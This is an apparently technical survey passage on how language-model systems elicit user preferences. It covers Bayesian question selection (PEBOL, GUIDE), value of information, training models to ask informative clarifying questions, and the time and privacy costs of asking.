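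*Bayesian Optimization with LLM-Based Acquisition Functions for Natural Language Preference Elicitation* (Austin, Korikov and colleagues, 2024) introduced one such system, PEBOL. It keeps two numbers for every item, the first for evidence that the person likes it and the second for evidence that they don't. Both start at 1, and the item's estimated appeal is the first divided by their sum. PEBOL picks an item whose appeal looks high or uncertain, has GPT-3.5 name one aspect of it, and asks whether the person likes that aspect, such as patriotic themes in a film.

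PEBOL turns the answer into a short statement, such as "patriotism" or "not patriotism". A small model trained to judge whether one text implies another (natural language inference) then estimates the probability that each item's description implies the statement. If that probability is 0.9, PEBOL adds 0.9 to the evidence for the item and 0.1 to the evidence against. After a first answer, this would raise the item's estimated appeal from 0.50 to 0.63. If the probability were 0.1, the appeal would fall to 0.37.

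Austin and colleagues tested PEBOL on sets of 100 films, restaurants and recipes, with simulated users who each liked one item. They scored each list of ten recommendations as one divided by the liked item's position, or zero if the item was missing. After ten questions about restaurants, PEBOL averaged 0.27, compared with 0.17 for Gemini Pro and 0.12 for GPT-3.5 when those models ran the conversation alone. PEBOL's lead over Gemini Pro was smaller for films (0.18 against 0.15) and recipes (0.17 against 0.16). PEBOL used a list of the aspects it had already asked about to avoid repetition, and without that list its restaurant score fell to 0.16.

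Austin and colleagues tested PEBOL only with yes/no answers. They suggest that a language model could extract the aspects mentioned in freer conversation, but leave this to future work. PEBOL's update would also handle some free-text replies badly. If a reader says they like match reports, PEBOL counts this as evidence against coaching guides because a coaching guide's description does not imply "match reports", even though many people like both.

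### How GUIDE adds new features

*GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can learn from statements in the person's own words. Its test task is recommending investment portfolios. The system's belief about the person's preferences consists of 200 possible sets of weights on dimensions such as risk tolerance. Each dimension combines measured features of a portfolio, such as its volatility and share of bonds.

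When an investor writes something, Claude Opus 4.7 judges how strongly the statement bears on each dimension, and in which direction. For example, "I love volatility" is evidence of high risk tolerance. The program then gives more probability to the sets of weights that fit those judgements and less to the others. It limits how far one statement can shift these probabilities, to help keep small differences from adding up to false confidence. Choices between two portfolios update the probabilities of the same 200 sets, so GUIDE can combine both kinds of evidence.

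Claude also lists any concerns that match none of the existing dimensions, and these can become new dimensions. A proposed dimension has to correspond to at least one feature in the portfolio data, cover something the existing dimensions don't, and avoid combining opposing features. An investor who mentions sustainability can add it as a dimension if the data include a measure of it. The first requirement stops Claude from inventing dimensions that no recommendation could reflect. It would also rule out a dimension for the tennis reader's daughter, unless the site recorded which articles suit children.

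GUIDE mostly interprets free text rather than scoring open questions. It uses expected information gain to decide which existing dimension to clarify, so it avoids asking about settled matters. But calculating that gain requires a set of possible answers, and Tiwari and colleagues do not describe how GUIDE would simulate or group free-text replies. The score also excludes the chance that a reply will introduce a new dimension.

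GUIDE also partly fixes the order of the conversation in advance. It starts with a discovery phase of at least two turns, in which it only looks for dimensions and clarifies them. In the next phase, it uses information gain to choose among comparisons of portfolios, questions about which dimension matters more, and questions about firm rules. It does not score open questions against these on the same scale.

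### GUIDE's investment tests

Tiwari and colleagues tested GUIDE on five simulated investors, including a cautious retiree and a young investor comfortable with risk. Claude Sonnet 5 played each investor using hidden weights. After every turn, each system recommended one of 75 portfolios. Regret is how much less the investor would value that portfolio than the best of the 75. The table gives averages over 50 runs per investor.

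| Turn | OPEN | PEBOL | GUIDE, comparisons only, no discovery | GUIDE, discovery then comparisons only | Full GUIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.678 | 0.651 | 0.444 | 0.279 | 0.278 |
| 5 | 0.560 | 0.461 | 0.237 | 0.042 | 0.038 |
| 8 | 0.519 | 0.400 | 0.126 | 0.025 | 0.056 |
| 15 | 0.455 | 0.348 | 0.081 | 0.027 | 0.081 |

By turn 5, GUIDE's regret was more than 90% lower than that of PEBOL or OPEN, which compares options using features that a language model invents. But the comparison favoured GUIDE, which used Claude Opus 4.7 while the other two used GPT-5.4 mini. GUIDE also started with data from a survey of real investors and with dimensions suited to investment. The hidden preferences were weighted sums of portfolio features, which is close to the form GUIDE assumes. GUIDE had a smaller advantage over plain language models that chose their own questions. It reached its lowest regret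 sooner than they did for two of the five investors and did about as well for the other three.

In tests of GUIDE with parts removed, adding the survey data to a version without discovery made almost no difference. Regret at turn 5 was 0.237 with the data and 0.233 without. Adding discovery cut it to 0.042. Tiwari and colleagues credit both components with GUIDE's good start, but these figures suggest that discovery accounts for most of it, at least for the average investor. The difference was already large after one turn, when the system had little information besides the investor's opening message. Much of discovery's benefit may therefore come from using what people volunteer.

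The full GUIDE system's regret more than doubled between turns 5 and 15, and ended no lower than that of the version without discovery. The version that used only comparisons after discovery improved until about turn 8 and then held steady, ending with a third of the full system's regret. Tiwari and colleagues attribute the full system's increase to competition between question types. Late in the conversation, a type that GUIDE has not used recently can look informative, and the answer then disturbs an estimate of the investor's preferences that was already good. They note that in normal use GUIDE would stop once its recommendations settled, but they do not report how much regret this would have avoided.

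This result also raises doubts about comparing different types of questions by information gain. If the likelihood for one type is too confident, its questions will look more informative than they are, and their answers will shift the belief too far. The same could happen with open questions, because their likelihoods depend on a model's reading of free text.

### When equal information differs in worth

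Even a perfect estimate of information gain may not identify the best question. De Lima and Yang (2026), in *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents*, give the example of a recruiter interviewing a candidate. Asking whether the candidate would relocate or whether they prefer coffee to tea could each provide one bit of information, but only the first matters much to the recruiter. A fixed list of useful topics would not solve the problem, because it would miss unexpected ones. For example, a candidate might mention that they once worked at NASA, which raises new questions.

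Part of this objection disappears if the belief covers only what matters, because the answer to the coffee question then adds no information to it. But some relevant questions can still be more valuable than others, and someone has to decide what is relevant.

A language model could make that judgement, but De Lima and Yang found that models often disagree about it. They gave 11 open-weight models (3 to 72 billion parameters) 142 short arguments on controversial subjects. For each of 71 topics, the models judged whether an argument provided information worth pursuing. Correlations between two models' scores were mostly between 0.2 and 0.6, and one small model, Phi-4-mini, had no correlation above 0.22 with any other. All 11 judged that an argument about multi-party systems provided such information when the topic was whether to adopt one. When the topic was opposing collectivism, some models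 scored the same argument near 1 and others scored it near 0.

Most pairs in this test combined an argument with a topic it was not written for, so the correlations probably exaggerate how much models would disagree about sensible questions. The study also had no human judgements of what was worth pursuing, so it can't show which models were right.

The differences still affected simulated interviews. Over 100 steps, one model's choices covered 23 topics on average and another's covered 45, compared with 33 for random choices. Some of the larger models avoided repetition, but only when the prompt included a statement that repeated information was less valuable. The conversation history alone was not enough. An elicitor that relies on a model's judgments of what is interesting may therefore cover many topics or few, depending on the model and the wording of the prompt.

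Decision theory offers a more principled answer, known as the value of information. It measures how much better a decision should turn out if the decision-maker hears the answer first:

value = Σ p̄(y) · (best expected outcome after answer y) − (best expected outcome now)

Suppose the elicitor has to recommend one article and succeeds only if it matches the reader's interest. With four equally likely hypotheses about that interest, the chance of success is 25%. Asking "Do you play tennis?" would raise it to 45%, and asking what the reader likes about tennis articles would raise it to 70%. The questions have similar information gains, 0.53 and 0.64 bits, but the open one increases the chance of success by more than twice as much.

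If the reader answers the open question by mentioning their serve, asking "Do you play tennis?" would still gain 0.36 bits, but it would raise the chance of success only from 70% to 72%. The answer would mostly make the elicitor more confident in a recommendation it would have made anyway.

De Lima and Yang point out that this measure requires a decision that the answers could improve, and that interviews for journalism or oral history may not have one. Preference elicitation usually does, because someone wants a recommendation or a prediction, so the reply from decision theory meets most of their objection in that setting. The reply is weaker for a general assistant that will use the same preferences for tasks nobody has yet thought of. The calculation also requires a value for how much the person cares about each outcome, which is often what the elicitor is trying to learn. And it can't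 assign a value to an answer that no hypothesis predicts, so it undervalues surprises, as information gain does.

GUIDE's score measures uncertainty about how the investor would rank the portfolios, so a question gets no credit if its answer wouldn't change any ranking. But the score counts uncertainty about the two worst portfolios as much as uncertainty about the two best, even though only the best will affect the recommendation.

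### Choosing between open and closed questions

Survey researchers use open questions when they don't know the range of possible answers, or when they want to find out how people understand a question before writing the final version. *Too Open for Opinion?* (2025) summarises this practice and argues that researchers who simulate surveys with language models should use more open questions. An elicitor similarly starts a conversation without knowing what matters to the person. Once it knows, closed questions are better for finding out how much each thing matters, because people struggle to put a number on their priorities.

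| What the elicitor needs to know | Suitable question |
|---|---|
| Which considerations matter to this person | Open: "What do you look for in a tennis article?" |
| How much one consideration matters against another | Comparison: a funny article or a well-researched one |
| Whether a preference is a firm rule | Yes/no: "Would you ever read one over 2,000 words?" |
| Why an answer contradicts everything so far | Open: "What put you off that one?" |

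This suggests asking open questions before closed ones. If the program's belief leaves out an important feature, the program will attribute the person's choices to the features it includes. A reader who picks short, simple articles for their daughter might seem to dislike serious writing, and more comparisons would only reinforce that mistake. An early open question gives the reader a chance to mention the daughter.

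The best evidence for this order comes from GUIDE. When the system followed discovery with comparisons alone, its final regret was about a third of what it was without discovery. In Hutson and colleagues' game, the most successful players also asked open questions before making a closed guess. Both studies show that open questions help, but neither tried the reverse order, so they don't show that open questions have to come first. Both results come from simulations in which language models gave the answers.

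Returning to open questions later may also help, because concrete examples can remind people of things they forgot to mention, as the test items seem to have done in the GATE study. A few comparisons might prompt the tennis reader in the same way. GUIDE allows for this to some extent by going back to discovery if a new dimension emerges during the comparisons. An experiment could test the idea by asking real people the same open and closed questions in different orders.

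## Training a model to choose good questions

Scoring questions during a conversation is slow. For Twenty Questions, *BED-LLM* used 15 hypotheses and 15 candidate questions, which requires 225 estimates from a language model before every turn. The alternative is to train the model once to ask good questions without a scoring program. Kriz, Berthon and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches on Twenty Questions in *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs*. A game took about 40 minutes with BED-LLM's scoring and 39 seconds with their trained model.

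A model can learn to ask good questions by copying conversations that turned out well, by being rewarded when its questions get informative answers, or by copying a Bayesian program.

### Copying conversations that worked

Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024), in *STaR-GATE*, turned GATE-style questioning into a training loop. They combined 500 everyday requests, such as one for a book recommendation, with 100 invented people. GPT-4 read each person's description and wrote an ideal response to each request. Training then repeats four steps:

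1. A small model, Mistral 7B, holds ten conversations about each request with a simulated user who has the description. Each conversation has at most three questions.
2. A program keeps the conversation after which the original Mistral model gives the ideal response the highest probability.
3. The current model writes its own response based on that conversation.
4. The original model learns to reproduce the questions and the response, and the result becomes the current model for the next round.

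After two rounds, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's responses to the original model's on 72% of new tasks.

Much of that improvement seems to have come from using the answers better rather than asking better questions. When the original model wrote both responses, the response based on the trained model's questions won only 57% of the time after two rounds, and 50% after three. Training may also have rewarded the wrong questions because of how some of the ideal responses were written. The ideal response for an astrophysicist preparing for a job interview compares unexpected interview questions to the mysterious letters she has been receiving. Asking about her mail would make that response more probable without improving the advice.

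*Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues, 2025) uses film profiles in place of ideal responses. A language model wrote the profiles from people's MovieLens ratings. Gemini 2.0 sorts the facts in each profile from general, such as favourite genres, to specific, such as a limited interest in animated musicals. It also writes the questions that these facts would answer. A program then removes the facts step by step, starting with the most specific, until the profile is empty. Each step produces a training example that pairs a partial profile with the question to ask next. After training on these examples, Gemma 7B asked general questions first and recovered more of the simulated users' profiles.

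This method orders questions by how general they are rather than by how much they reveal. If nearly everyone who likes action films also likes special effects, asking an action fan about special effects reveals little more, but the model still learns to ask. The model also learns only by copying good examples, so it is never shown bad questions. *TO-GATE* (2025) addresses this by penalising ineffective questions.

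### Rewarding a question for what its answer reveals

When a program keeps a whole conversation, it credits every question in it, including any that were useless. Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different outputs and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn high rewards, can credit each question separately. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, used it to train a model that asks questions on behalf of an agent handling customer requests. The reward for question Q and answer A is

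reward = (1/L) · [log P(G | x, Q, A) − log P(G | x)]

where G is a written statement of what the customer wants, L is its length in tokens, x is the conversation so far, and P is the probability the model gives to G. The reward is positive if the answer makes the true goal more probable, and zero if the model asks nothing.

Suppose the tennis reader wants coaching tips, and the elicitor gives that hypothesis a probability of 0.25. The elicitor asks what they like about tennis articles. A reply about technique raises the probability to 0.7, so the reward before dividing by length is log₂(0.7/0.25) = 1.49 bits. Any other reply lowers the probability to 0.1, for a reward of −1.32 bits. This reader mentions technique 70% of the time, so the average reward is 0.64 bits, the same as the question's expected information gain.

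This reward suits open questions much better than scoring at every turn does. The program gets one reply from a simulated user and measures how much that reply changed the probability of the true goal, so it doesn't have to list or group the possible replies. This only works in training, when the true goal is available.

Deng, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3 1.7B to ask questions on retail tasks, then tested it on other retail tasks and on airline bookings. Averaged over the two tests, the agent completed 17.8% of tasks with the trained model's questions, 15.4% with no questions and 14.9% with the untrained model's questions. The trained model asked 1.3 times per task, compared with 4.2 for the untrained model. When the model was instead trained to ask questions that another model rated highly, the agent completed only 13.2% of tasks.

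These differences are small, and one control suggests that some of them could be due to luck. The training method compares several questions at the same point in a conversation and reinforces those with above-average rewards. The second term in the formula is the same for all these questions, so dropping it should not change which ones the method reinforces. Yet without that term, the success rate fell to 12.8%. The airline test had only 50 tasks, so a few chance successes would noticeably change the result.

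A similar reward had a clearer effect in Twenty Questions. In *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for winning and for every rise in the probability it assigned to the secret word. Their four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model won 33.7% of games, compared with 24.4% when the main reward was for winning and 13.3% before reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-V3.2, a far larger model without this training, won 14.4%.

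They counted falls in probability as zero, which made training more stable but favours questions with noisy answers. In the tennis example, the misleading replies would no longer count against the question, so its average reward would rise from 0.64 to 1.04 bits.

Kriz and colleagues used expected information gain itself as the reward, so the reward for a question didn't depend on which answer it happened to get. They calculated it over a fixed list of 200 animals, with GPT-5 estimating the chance of each answer for each animal. Their model, Gemma 4 E4B, learned to reason before asking. It solved more games than the untrained model, including games about plants, celebrities and countries, which it had not trained on. It also outperformed BED-LLM in most categories. A version trained to ask questions without reasoning beforehand had inconsistent results on the new categories.

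The list of hypotheses matters as much in training as in scoring. When Kriz and colleagues trained a model on a list of 100 mammals, "Is it a mammal?" scored almost nothing because the answer was always yes. The resulting model was worse than the untrained one at identifying other animals. It was also worse at identifying mammals than a model trained on 100 animals of all kinds. An elicitor for news articles could have a similar problem. If everyone in its training data reads only for themselves, it will learn not to ask who the articles are for, so it won't find out about the tennis reader's daughter.

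### Copying a Bayesian program

A program with an explicit belief can also serve as a teacher. Li, Chang and Garcia (2026), in *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to copy such a program on three puzzles:

- Recommend a film to a simulated user who scores films by a weighted sum of eight attributes. The model asks ten questions, each comparing two films the user has seen, then picks one of 40 unseen films.
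- Work out three hidden logic circuits, which have 24 possible outputs in total, after asking for 18 of them.
- Find a secret five-letter word in a list of 40, using feedback on the letters in each guess.

The teacher updates its belief after each answer and asks the question with the highest expected information gain. It completed about 3,400 to 3,600 practice rounds of each puzzle, and a separate copy of Llama learned each puzzle from the transcripts. Some copies trained only on the teacher's questions and final decisions. Others also trained on its belief, written out before each step. In the film puzzle, the belief was an estimate of the eight weights, followed at the end by a score for each of the 40 films.

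The table shows the results on new rounds. The normalised rank is 0 if the model recommends the user's favourite of the 40 films and 1 if it recommends their least favourite.

| | Films: normalised rank | Films: favourite chosen | Circuits: all three solved | Words: average guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Llama | 0.50 | 3.2% | 0% | 32.0 |
| Trained on questions and decisions | 0.40 | 8.5% | 92.0% | 19.2 |
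| Trained on written beliefs too | 0.10 | 34.5% | 92.7% | 3.4 |
| Bayesian teacher | 0.07 | 41.0% | 100% | 2.3 |

An improvement from 0.50 to 0.10 means the recommended film went from about 20th in the user's ranking to about fifth. But untrained Llama is a very weak baseline because it wrote every film question in an invalid format, so it learned nothing about the user and its recommendation was close to a random pick. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model that did best in the benchmark's published results, scored about 0.16 with different prompts.

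Writing down the belief made a big difference for films and words but almost none for circuits, where the answers to the questions are most of the solution. To find out why, Li, Chang and Garcia took the film model trained without beliefs and replaced one part of its work at a time. When it received the teacher's questions and answers but still made its own recommendation, it chose the favourite 8.5% of the time, no more often than before. When a Bayesian program made the recommendation from the model's own questions and answers, it chose the favourite 30.5% of the time. So the model had learned to ask useful questions but could not work out what the answers implied. Writing out the weights and scores let it do that calculation in steps.

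Written beliefs can also introduce errors that the model never corrects. In about 2% of the word puzzles, the model dropped the secret word from its written list of candidates. It then usually repeated one wrong guess until it ran out of turns, probably because the teacher never made this mistake and so never showed how to recover from it.

### How much the choice of teacher mattered

Li, Chang and Garcia also trained models to copy a teacher that kept the same kind of belief but asked random questions. With written beliefs, these models chose the favourite film 17.6% of the time, compared with 34.5% for the models that copied informative questions. They solved 59% of the circuit puzzles, compared with 92.7%, and found 71% of the words within three guesses, compared with 92%.

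The film result exaggerates the value of good questions. The two teachers chose the favourite 37.3% and 41.0% of the time, a much smaller difference than between the models trained to copy them. The model trained to copy random questions kept repeating itself and covered only about two different pairs of films in ten turns. This is likely because the test always used the model's most probable output, which leaves no room for randomness. The circuit result is better evidence, because the teachers solved 70% and 100%, a difference similar to that between the models.

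Llama 3.1 70B, a larger language model, was a poor teacher. It played the same practice rounds, with a program restricting it to valid moves, and another 8B model copied its questions and decisions. That 8B model solved no circuit puzzles and chose the favourite film 5.2% of the time. The models that copied the Bayesian teacher in the same way solved 92.0% of the puzzles and chose the favourite film 8.5% of the time. The 70B model had solved only 0.2% of the practice circuits, so there were few correct solutions to copy. A current model would probably be a better teacher.

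More accurate teachers did not always produce better students. With written beliefs, a teacher with a more precise belief about the film weights raised the share of favourites chosen from 34.5% to 40.9%. But for circuits, an exact teacher lowered the share solved from 92.7% to 84.0%. Each result comes from a single training run, so some of these differences could be luck.

The teacher needs a list of every possible question and a formula for the probability of each answer, which rules out open questions. The simulated film user also never hesitates or makes a mistake. The study therefore shows that a small model can learn to elicit preferences of a simple, known form, which is much easier than learning a real person's taste.

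### Whether the skill carries over

An elicitor would be far more useful if, after learning to ask about films, it could ask equally well about holidays. Li, Chang and Garcia tested for this kind of transfer by training a model on two of their three puzzles and testing it on the third, with each puzzle held out in turn. They gave every puzzle the same answer format so that formatting errors would not hide a skill that had transferred.

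The skill did not carry over to unfamiliar puzzles, where the trained models chose the favourite film 2.8% of the time, compared with 2.2% for untrained Llama, and needed 30.0 guesses per word, compared with 30.6. Neither solved any circuit puzzles, and training made the questions on those puzzles worse. Untrained Llama's questions drew out enough information to identify the circuits in 46% of rounds, compared with 5% for the trained model's.

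They also trained models on a narrower skill, ranking eight possible questions by information gain. On an unfamiliar puzzle, these models never beat both untrained Llama and a control model trained on shuffled rankings. The models had learned procedures for particular puzzles rather than a general sense of which questions are informative.

Reinforcement learning with questions in ordinary language has transferred somewhat better. Kriz and colleagues trained a model to play a version of Twenty Questions about diseases, then had it question simulated patients, and GPT-5 made the diagnosis from the transcript. For skin conditions that were not in the training list, accuracy rose from 90.5% with the untrained model's questions to 94.7%, or four more correct diagnoses out of 95. In other specialties, it rose from 84.8% to 90.2%, or five more out of 92. These gains are encouraging, but the evidence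 is slight. Auzina and colleagues report that training on Twenty Questions also helped with customer service and personalisation, which is closer to learning preferences.

One possible explanation is that a guessing game and a medical interview both involve narrowing down familiar possibilities with ordinary questions, while a circuit puzzle and a film recommendation share little besides the mathematics. If so, training on films should help more with books than with email addresses. But the training methods also differed, so we can't tell from these studies whether this explanation is right.

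### Asking constantly or never

Rewarding a model only for informative questions doesn't train it to stop asking and use the answers. When Andukuri and colleagues trained their model only on the questions, not the responses, it forgot how to respond and kept asking questions. Its questions still made GPT-4's ideal responses more probable with each round, so the model appeared to be improving on the training measure, but GPT-4 judged its actual responses less and less favorably.

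Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs*, had a related problem with Twenty Questions, where their model rarely made a specific guess. They first trained it only on rewards for winning quickly, then added a reward for information gain. This more than doubled the success rate of a seven-billion-parameter model, but a model twice that size improved by only 4.2 percentage points on animals and 1.8 on plants.

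*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) reports the opposite failure. It tested models on questions about financial tables, and about 16% of the questions were ambiguous. A model trained on example conversations containing clarifying questions never asked one itself. Always asking also gave poor results. On a scale from 0 to 1, an untrained model's answer accuracy was 0.312 when it answered immediately and 0.177 when it had to ask first.

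Li, Wu and Meng therefore combined a reward for informative answers with a separate one for asking at the right time. The model gains 0.3 if it asks about an ambiguous request and loses 0.3 if it fails to ask about one or asks about a clear request. The new model's accuracy was 0.795, compared with 0.581 for the model that never asked. It asked about 87% of ambiguous requests and 26% of clear ones, but clear requests are so much more common that about three in five of its questions were probably unnecessary.

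This remedy requires someone to label each request as ambiguous or clear. Requests that depend on taste are harder to label this way, because there is nearly always more to learn about the person's preferences.

### Learning the habits of a simulated user

Records of people's past choices don't show how they would answer new questions, so all these methods rely on simulated respondents, and the trained model may adapt to their habits. The simplest way to check for this is to test the trained model with a different simulated user. When Andukuri and colleagues did this, their model's win rate fell from 72% to 65% with one replacement and peaked at 62% with another. They suggest that this may be partly because the replacements were worse at playing the role. Auzina and colleagues' model did about as well with new simulated users, but its questions were about facts, on which different simulated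 users should mostly agree.

A simulated user can also be too helpful. Deng, Li and colleagues warn that if it reveals the customer's goal in reply to any vague question, the model can earn high rewards without learning what to ask. They therefore used a strict simulated user, which gives information only when a question is specific and relevant. This stops the model from earning rewards with vague questions, but it probably also discourages broad, open ones. If asked "What do you look for in an article?", a real reader may well mention their daughter, while a strict simulated user would say nothing useful. Training with several simulated users, some more talkative than others, might be a better compromise.

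### When nobody knows the right answer

Kriz and colleagues rewarded expected information gain, which can be calculated from a list of hypotheses without knowing the right answer. A reward for how far a reply moves the model towards the truth can only be calculated if the truth is known, like the secret word in Twenty Questions. In *RPS*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a program to draw out facts that people involved in legal cases might withhold, and rewarded it for the share of the missing information that each turn recovered. They could calculate this share because they already had the case documents, but no one, including the reader, has a comparable record of a reader's taste.

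The usual substitute is a description that a language model has written or expanded, which is easy to produce. Andukuri and colleagues got almost the same win rate when Llama 3 8B wrote the ideal responses as when GPT-4 did (65% compared with 66%). But the elicitor learns to recover the description, including its mistakes and omissions. In the film study by Montazeralghaem and colleagues, the simulated user answers "I don't know" to any question that the profile doesn't cover, so the model can't learn that the question was a good one.

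A person's actual choices would be a better target. A designer could take 30 articles that a reader has rated, build the simulated user from 20 of the ratings, and reward each question for making the other ten easier to predict. This would reward agreement with the reader's own judgements instead of with a model's description of them. However, the simulated user's answers could contain only what the 20 ratings imply about the reader and what the language model assumes about similar people, so questions that would reveal something new about a real reader would still receive too little reward.

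## Deciding when another question is worth its cost

Training a model in advance removes most of the delay in choosing a question, but the person still has to read each question, think and reply, and may have to wait while the elicitor chooses the next one. They also give away personal information. An elicitor should keep asking only while the answers are likely to be worth the time, effort and loss of privacy.

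### The delay in choosing a question

A program that scores questions spends most of its time on calls to the language model. Suppose it keeps N hypotheses, compares M candidate questions and has reached turn t of the conversation. A system like BED-LLM makes one call to list hypotheses and one to write questions. It then checks each new hypothesis against every earlier answer, and estimates the answer to every question under every hypothesis:

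calls = 2 + N(t − 1) + NM

With 15 hypotheses and 15 questions, the tenth turn takes about 362 calls. Keeping old hypotheses saves some checks, but replacing rejected ones adds others. The largest term is NM, so cutting the hypotheses from 15 to 10 reduces the total to 242. Most calls are short and can run in parallel, so the person's wait also depends on the hardware.

*BED-LLM* reports how long each version of its system took to play 100 games of Twenty Questions about animals, using the model Qwen2.5-72B.

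| Method | Running time | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Model writes one question | 26 min | 45% |
| Model reasons, then writes one question | 35 min | 51% |
| Model picks from the candidate questions itself | 45 min | 61% |
| Complete system | 2 h 29 min | 95% |
| Most even split | 2 h 31 min | 87% |
| Predictive entropy | 2 h 46 min | 85% |
| No rejection of contradictory hypotheses | 3 h 11 min | 46% |
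| Uncertainty measured over hypotheses | 41 h 14 min | 68% |

The complete system took 5.6 times as long as simple prompting and won about twice as many games. Leaving out the noise term saved no time. Leaving out the rejection step made the system slower, because bad hypotheses led to longer games. Letting the model pick from the candidates took less than a third of the complete system's time but achieved only about a third of its improvement over prompting.

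The complete system averaged about 90 seconds per game. Kriz and colleagues measured 40 minutes for a game with the same kind of scoring, so the ratios in the table are more useful than the times.

### The time and effort of answering

In *ProCompNav*, Kwon, Lee and colleagues (2026) timed people's answers to questions from a robot that had to find a particular piece of furniture, such as one of several cabinets in a home. In an online experiment, 20 people looked at a picture of the target and answered questions taken from simulated searches. The median answer time was 9.25 seconds for open questions and 2.69 seconds for yes/no questions. All 20 people preferred the yes/no questions overall, choosing them in 96 of 100 comparisons.

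These times would reverse the ranking of the two tennis questions. "What do you like about tennis articles?" yields 0.64 bits, or about 0.07 bits per second of answering time. "Do you play tennis?" yields only 0.53 bits, but at about 0.20 bits per second, which is almost three times as fast.

Participants in the GATE study also found yes/no questions less demanding than open ones. *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (2025) notes that open survey questions take more thought and typing, particularly on phones, and that this can lead people to answer carelessly or not at all.

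However, the times from the furniture experiment may not apply to questions about taste or values. The picture stayed on the screen, so people could answer by looking at it. The median open answer was one word long, and 89% had three words or fewer. Someone explaining what they enjoy reading would probably take longer and reveal more. Some yes/no questions, such as whether stealing is ever acceptable, can also be slow to answer. The ratio between open and yes/no answer times could therefore be larger or smaller for questions about preferences.

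The participants' preference for yes/no questions is also hard to interpret. Each person answered 27 open questions but only 13 yes/no ones, so they may have preferred the yes/no session partly because it was shorter. All were unpaid volunteers from South Korea in their twenties or thirties, recruited through colleagues and acquaintances.

Quick answers, such as yes or no, can also do more harm when they are wrong. In simulated searches, Kwon and colleagues reversed 20% of the yes/no answers, and the robot's success rate fell from 23.7% to 17.1%. The success rate of a similar system that asked open questions fell only from 17.5% to 16.9% when they changed one detail in 20% of the answers. A wrong yes or no can make the robot rule out the target immediately, while the other details in an open answer may still be correct.

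The timing of questions also matters. In a second experiment, 14 of 20 people preferred to wait nearly three minutes and then answer three questions in a row, rather than answer one question roughly every minute. An assistant working on a long task could reduce interruptions by saving up questions that don't need an immediate answer.

People may make up some of the time they spend answering questions by reviewing responses faster. Zheng and colleagues found that people who had answered clarifying questions spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing each response, compared with 81 seconds for those who had not. But the people who had answered questions also missed more errors, so a designer shouldn't count the whole 26-second difference as a benefit.

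### The cost of disclosure

Asking whether the tennis reader has children might reveal that they choose articles for their daughter. Information gain includes the benefit of learning this but not the loss of privacy. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) warn that an elicitor trying to reduce its uncertainty may ask for sensitive details, such as medical symptoms. They recommend collecting as little personal data as possible and letting people decline to answer.

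A designer could also penalise sensitive questions more heavily, so that the elicitor asks them only when the answer matters a lot. This would favour less intrusive wording. "Who are you choosing articles for?" could reveal the same useful fact as a question about children, while leaving the reader free to say "someone who has just started playing".

### Asking only if the answer could change the decision

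In decision theory, a question is worth asking only if the expected improvement in the decision is greater than the cost of asking. Dong and colleagues trace the idea to work by Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer in 1961 and Ronald Howard in 1966. At each turn, their program calculates the value of every candidate question and subtracts its cost. It asks the question with the highest result, or stops and acts if no result is positive.

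Under this rule, a very informative question may not be worth asking. Suppose the elicitor has to recommend either a coaching guide or a match report. The reader is equally likely to be a beginner or an experienced club player, and the table gives each type of reader's chance of enjoying each article.

| | Coaching guide | Match report |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Club player | 0.7 | 0.6 |

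Asking which kind of player the reader is would gain one bit of information, the most that any question with two answers can provide. But the guide is the better choice for both kinds, so the elicitor would recommend it after either answer and succeed 80% of the time, the same as without asking. The question improves the prediction of how much the reader will enjoy the guide, but it doesn't improve the decision, so it isn't worth any of the reader's time.

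Now suppose that club players have only a 0.3 chance of enjoying the guide. If the elicitor doesn't ask, the guide is still the better recommendation, but it succeeds only 60% of the time. If the elicitor asks, it can recommend the guide to beginners and the match report to club players, and succeed 75% of the time. The question still provides one bit of information, but it now raises the chance of success by 15 percentage points.

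Apart from its cost, a question can't make the best decision worse on average, because the elicitor can always ignore the answer. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* proves this for an elicitor that has accurate probabilities and the same choice of actions before and after the question. In practice, an elicitor that misreads an answer can make a worse recommendation than if it had not asked.

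To apply the rule, the designer has to measure benefits and costs in the same unit. Time is one possibility. Suppose a bad recommendation wastes a minute of the reader's time, and the answering times from the furniture experiment apply. With the four original hypotheses about the tennis reader, the elicitor's options are:

| Questions asked | Chance of success | Reading time saved | Answering time | Net saving |
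|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 0 s | 0 s | 0 s |
| "Do you play tennis?" | 45% | 12 s | 2.7 s | 9.3 s |
| "What do you like about tennis articles?" | 70% | 27 s | 9.3 s | 17.8 s |
| Two yes/no questions | 81% | 33.6 s | 5.4 s | 28.2 s |

The last row assumes that the elicitor follows "Do you play tennis?" with another yes/no question that separates the two most likely hypotheses, and that each answer is 90% reliable. If it can ask only one question, the open question is better, even though it provides fewer bits per second. If it can ask two, the yes/no questions are better unless the reader has to wait more than about ten seconds for each, though neither would reveal the daughter.

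A question is also more useful when its answer will inform several decisions. Suppose the reader has already answered the open question by mentioning their serve. "Do you play tennis?" would then raise the chance of success only from 70% to 72%. That saves 1.2 seconds per recommendation, but the question takes 2.7 seconds to answer, so it is worth asking only if the elicitor will use the answer for at least three recommendations. A long-term assistant can therefore justify more questions than a program that makes a single choice, provided the person's preferences stay the same.

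An elicitor that looks only one question ahead can stop too soon, because some questions, like the pair about "serious" articles, improve the decision only when asked together.

### Fixed budgets and thresholds

A simpler policy is to ask a fixed number of questions, but any number will be too many for some people and too few for others. *Asking What Matters* (2026) found that, with clarifying questions about programming tasks, success levelled off as the number of questions increased, and users could answer a smaller share of them.

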